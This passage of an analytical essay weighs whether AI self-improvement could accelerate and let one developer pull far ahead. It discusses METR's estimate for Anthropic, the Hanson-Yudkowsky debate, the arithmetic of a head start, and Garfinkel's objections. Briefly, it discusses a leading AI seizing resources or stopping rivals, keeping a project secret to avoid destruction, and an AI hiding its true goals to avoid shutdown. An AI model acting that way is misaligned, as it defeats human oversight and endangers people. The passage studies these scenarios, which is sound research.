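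Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. The ECI shows the same pattern. I think this is his better argument, because the simple model assumes that software twice as good does twice as much research. If that assumption is wrong, progress can fail to accelerate even when r is greater than 1.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

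Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with a measurable quantity, which is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on the ECI. If r is 1 and each e-fold improvement in software adds 6.5 points, progress keeps accelerating on its own when each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

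They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the latest gain.

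Naam (2026) is more sceptical, writing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He links to the same model, but the paper's own figures give a much smaller gap, since 15% is only 1.7 times 9%. That gap depends heavily on the fourfold gain from the staff survey. In another survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those numbers instead raises the required increase to about 3.5 to 7 times, which overlaps with Naam's range.

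In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published the most detailed outside study so far of AI's effect on AI research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

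Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the main measurement behind this, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of this evidence, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

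METR and Naam mostly address different questions. METR estimated how fast models were improving while Anthropic kept adding staff and computing power. Naam asks whether progress would keep accelerating without such additions. If better AI doubled research output once but further improvements did not raise it again, METR would find progress at twice the old rate, and Naam would still be right that the loop of AI improving AI could not sustain itself.

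They do conflict on whether progress has accelerated at all. Naam writes in a heading that we are not seeing signs of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone are consistent with this view, since they could reflect a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern. METR had data on them, so its answer deserves more weight here. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This counts against Naam more directly, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

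In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites METR's finding as one reason he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Forecasts like his don't independently confirm METR's estimate, and they also depend on the acceleration continuing. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will have this effect. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in work that is hard to specify as a task. His argument is a good reason to distrust surveys of productivity, but it is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which is based on how good the resulting models were.

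AI may also speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 research tasks, scoring each model by how much of the gap it closed between a working baseline and a perfect result. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. A perfect result may be impossible on some tasks, so these scores don't show how the models compare with human researchers. The unevenness still matters because, as Cunningham and colleagues show, if AI improves only one part of the process, progress can surge and then stall when the other parts become the limit. In their example, low-level code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double its speed.

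## Whether one system could pull far ahead of the rest

Bostrom's special case, in which enhancement is worth most, requires one agent to get far ahead of all the others. Hanson and Garfinkel both think such a lead is unlikely.

### A company that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the 2008 posts in which the two argued on a shared blog about whether one system could pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret, using each version to make the next, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

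Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Few people had understood so early what computers could do, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped the team much. He thought good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

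Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse doesn't change its user's brain, whereas an AI that discovers a better way to store memories can rewrite itself to use it. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than Engelbart's team did, but a weaker reason to expect one AI to outpace its rivals, which could be rewriting themselves too.

### Content and architecture

Hanson thought the disagreement was about what makes a mind capable. He used "architecture" for a system's most basic design features, and "content" for the many small pieces that developers can add or replace separately. If content matters most, developers who share it will improve together, but if architecture matters most, a project that finds a few deep insights could leave everyone else behind.

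Hanson imagined twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply its ability by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. He considered that nowhere near enough to take over the world, which he thought would take more than twenty orders of magnitude, starting from an AI much weaker than a person. Yudkowsky estimated two to six orders of magnitude between the point where self-improvement takes off and advanced nanotechnology, with more to follow. On Yudkowsky's figures, Hanson's twenty insights might therefore get an AI as far as nanotechnology. But neither had much evidence that so many powerful insights existed.

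Hanson compared minds to cities. New York works well because of countless details, and nobody expects a sudden theory of cities to produce a city vastly better than the rest. He also defended Cyc, a project led by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko, an earlier self-improving program, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc's knowledge was mostly fake. He said that if someone replaced every English name in it with a random symbol, the program could be said to know hardly anything about the real world.

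Hanson thought history suggested watching for a transition, some time in the next century, to world economic growth roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster. At 100 times the growth rate, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double about every 55 days. But he disputed that a single project would capture this growth. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to one hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

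### Chimpanzees, humans and the spread of ideas

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a runaway lead was the human species. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the two lineages separated a few million years ago. He imagined a sceptic, watching early hominids, who wrongly predicts that chimpanzees will do nearly as well because they share most of the same genes and can trade ideas with their cousins. Such trade would not work because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth.

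Hanson answered that chimpanzees fell behind because they couldn't copy what made humans successful. Useful genes rarely cross between species, whereas people can imitate one another. He pointed out that the gains from farming and industry were shared more evenly than those from the arrival of humans, and attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. He therefore asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the others.

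One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that AI projects differed too much in design for the AIs to exchange parts of their minds. He added that even if AIs did trade improvements, humans could not install them, so a group of AIs might advance together and leave humanity behind. This second argument is a strong reply to anyone who expects competition between AIs to protect people. But it doesn't require any one AI to pull ahead of the others, so it doesn't support Bostrom's special case.

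Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in a live debate in 2011. Hanson said that firms in every industry try to keep secrets and mostly fail. Yudkowsky replied that the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, spends more on secrecy and succeeds. He also recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took ten years to go out of business. This gives each side some support, since large leads can exist and last, but even a fivefold advantage did not quickly drive out the competition.

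In October 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, as evidence against Hanson, because it needed no accumulated human knowledge and had a simpler design than earlier versions of AlphaGo. Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that one more was little evidence of how complex a system would have to be to do most of what people do. His reply was reasonable for a program that plays a board game, but it is harder to defend for today's language models, which use one basic method to learn law, programming and mathematics.

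Hanson kept most of his position in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, a podcaster who considers AI an extreme danger. He suggested that human-level AI could be a century away, judging by how slowly machines were taking over human jobs. He still expected the world economy's doubling time to fall eventually to about two months. He also argued that a small part of the world can't easily grow faster than the whole, because growth depends on collecting and spreading innovations.

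Shapira's best reply is that a discovery could spread through a single large AI in less than a millisecond. The system would benefit from spreading ideas internally without sharing them with anyone else. This would matter a great deal if the system already did most of the world's research, but a system that did only a small part would still learn more from everyone else's discoveries than from its own.

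### How much a head start is worth

In the 2011 debate, an audience member asked whether one project would be more likely to dominate if AI went quickly from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Both speakers agreed that it would, provided everything else kept moving at the same speed.

Suppose a leading project reaches every level of ability a fixed time before its nearest rival. If ability grows at a steady exponential rate, the ratio of their abilities never changes. For example, if ability doubles every six months, a project that is three months ahead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival.

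Now suppose that each doubling of ability also doubles the growth rate. The leader's ability is then proportional to 1/(T − t), which heads towards infinity at time T. The rival is where the leader was a time τ ago, so its ability is proportional to 1/(T − t + τ). Dividing the first by the second gives

leader's ability / rival's ability = 1 + τ/(T − t)

The leader is 1.2 times as capable as its rival when 5τ remains and 11 times as capable when τ/10 remains.

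| Time left before T | Ratio with a three-month lead | Ratio with a half-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 4 | 1.5 |
| 9 days | 11 | 2.7 |

A head start therefore matters far more if self-improvement accelerates, which requires a returns parameter above 1 in the previous section's model. Leaks shorten τ, and the right-hand column shows the effect. But leaks would have to speed up as growth does, because a month's delay before a new idea reaches rivals is short when ability doubles every year and very long when it doubles every week.

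Even an elevenfold lead over each rival might not be decisive. If there are ten projects and the other nine are equally capable, the leader has 18% of their combined ability at a ratio of 2 and 55% at a ratio of 11. Nor can any real system follow the formula all the way to T. If every project eventually reaches the same physical limits, the rivals get there a time τ after the leader, and the ratio falls back to 1. Before then, the leader would have to use its advantage to gain a lasting one, such as by seizing resources or stopping the others.

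Secrecy matters for the same reason. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his argument would still hold if an AI took two years to take off rather than a week. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

### Garfinkel's "brain in a box"

Hanson's objection concerns what happens once an AI starts improving itself, while Garfinkel questions whether it would begin with a lead at all. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018) describes the standard disaster story, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else and pursues a simple goal given by its designers, with terrible results. Garfinkel doubts that we should expect such a jump.

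Garfinkel developed the point in a long podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The classic story begins when AI does only narrow jobs and has changed the world little. Then, within a day or a month, someone has the equivalent of a human brain on a computer. Garfinkel called this a "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. He distinguished it from the later jump from human level to superintelligence, which writers had discussed much more.

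Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI would take over more tasks each year while individual systems gradually became more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be better than people at most things and would exist alongside many other very capable systems. He also took seriously a suggestion by Eric Drexler, then a colleague at Oxford, that specialised systems might keep performing most tasks.

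Garfinkel responded to the objection that an AI good at science would quickly build a general one by arguing that science isn't a single task. Making better computer chips, for example, involves many jobs, including designing the chips, building factories and finding materials. He expected AI to take over such jobs one by one, with no particular year in which science went from manual to automatic.

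He put the chance of a very large jump, of the kind described in the classic arguments, below 10%. He gave at least a one in three chance that the world would eventually change radically faster than it does now. If it did, he thought there was less than a 5% chance that the shift to the faster pace would take two years or less. He stressed that these numbers were rough.

Garfinkel considered the evolution of human intelligence the most promising argument against his own view. Chimpanzees make only crude tools, yet humans, separated from them by relatively few generations, reached the Moon. He wanted someone to examine what changed in human evolution and whether AI development had anything similar, and said he knew of no more than about a page of writing that tried. Hanson's explanation is that human culture gave little benefit until it passed a threshold. If so, AI could make a similar jump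 only if it still had a comparable threshold to cross. Today's models learned from human culture from the start, so they have probably already passed that particular threshold.

Another objection comes from forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon. In 2020 Garfinkel granted that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened. If forecasts such as Patel's, of superintelligence by 2030, came true, they would therefore be strong evidence against his view. So far, though, AI progress has looked much more like the gradual expansion he described. People had years of increasingly general chatbots and programming tools before AI began to prove famous conjectures.

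### Goals, abilities and "most possible designs"

Garfinkel's other two objections are about an advanced AI's goals. In the classic story, engineers first build a very intelligent system and then choose its goal. He argued that in machine learning they develop the intelligence and the goal together. For example, if engineers reward a cleaning robot only for reducing dust, it will tear up cushions to find more dust. They would notice this long before the robot became superintelligent, and they couldn't sell a useful one until they had found a better way to convey what they wanted.

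Large language models only partly fit what Garfinkel expected. Developers first train them to predict text, which produces broad abilities, and mostly shape their behaviour afterwards. That order is closer to the classic story than he expected. But he was right that a system trained on human language and feedback would usually interpret instructions with common sense, unlike the hypothetical machine that turns the world into paperclips when asked to make more of them.

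Garfinkel also admitted that there could be an "unhappy valley" in between. An AI that plans cities might seem to have roughly the goals its designers intended, but differ in ways too subtle for them to detect. It might even hide the difference to avoid being shut down. Garfinkel replied that if progress is gradual, weaker systems should fail at this kind of deception first and give people some warning. He acknowledged that this reassurance weakens as progress becomes more sudden.

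Finally, he objects to the inference that because most possible goals would lead a very capable agent to do terrible things, the AI we build probably will too. Most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, since only one combination has them all shut, but this doesn't tell us what aircraft engineers will make. To predict a technology we have to look at the process that produces it, and AI developers are trying to make something people can use.

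Garfinkel's argument weakens the case that agents seeking more intelligence would cause disaster. He does not deny that more intelligence would help an agent with almost any goal, and a well-designed research assistant might have excellent reasons to want to think better.

In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that none of his objections was decisive and that he was fairly optimistic about the value of work on AI safety. Two years later he told Lempel and colleagues that he was more sympathetic to some newer arguments for concern than to the classic ones, but that nobody had yet worked out the newer ones in enough detail.

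### How close the leading developers are

No developer is far ahead of the rest in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the best available. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

Even the models that companies keep to themselves seem fairly close in capability. On 5 October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. The next day, OpenAI announced its results on hundreds of mathematical problems, also from an internal model. The timing is only a rough guide, because outsiders don't know how long each company had been using its model.

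The leaks Hanson describes are easy to find. One channel is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts imply that distillation shortens τ, but neither shows by how much.

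A developer can't distil a model it has no access to, so a laboratory that keeps its best system private also protects its lead. The gap between companies' public models may then understate the real gap. Distillation also takes computing power. The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

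The speed of progress matters too. If a leader's models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a three-month lead represents as much improvement as a six-month lead used to. METR's estimate was lower when it included other developers' models, which could be an early sign that Anthropic is pulling away, but the figures are too uncertain to show it.

Hanson was right about several important things. Progress has come from large organisations that depend on the rest of the economy for chips, electricity and data, and no small team working alone has overtaken the rest of the world. Rivals have quickly copied one another's methods. He also told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to take in much of what humanity already knows, and language models do this by training on enormous amounts of human writing.

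He was wrong about how they would do it. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Developers have since come much closer to that with general learning methods than anyone did by entering facts by hand, as Cyc's team had. They also don't trade pieces of knowledge between systems the way he imagined. The leading companies keep their best models secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of distillation to build competitors. Much of the spread he expected from shared standards and trade now happens against the leader's wishes.
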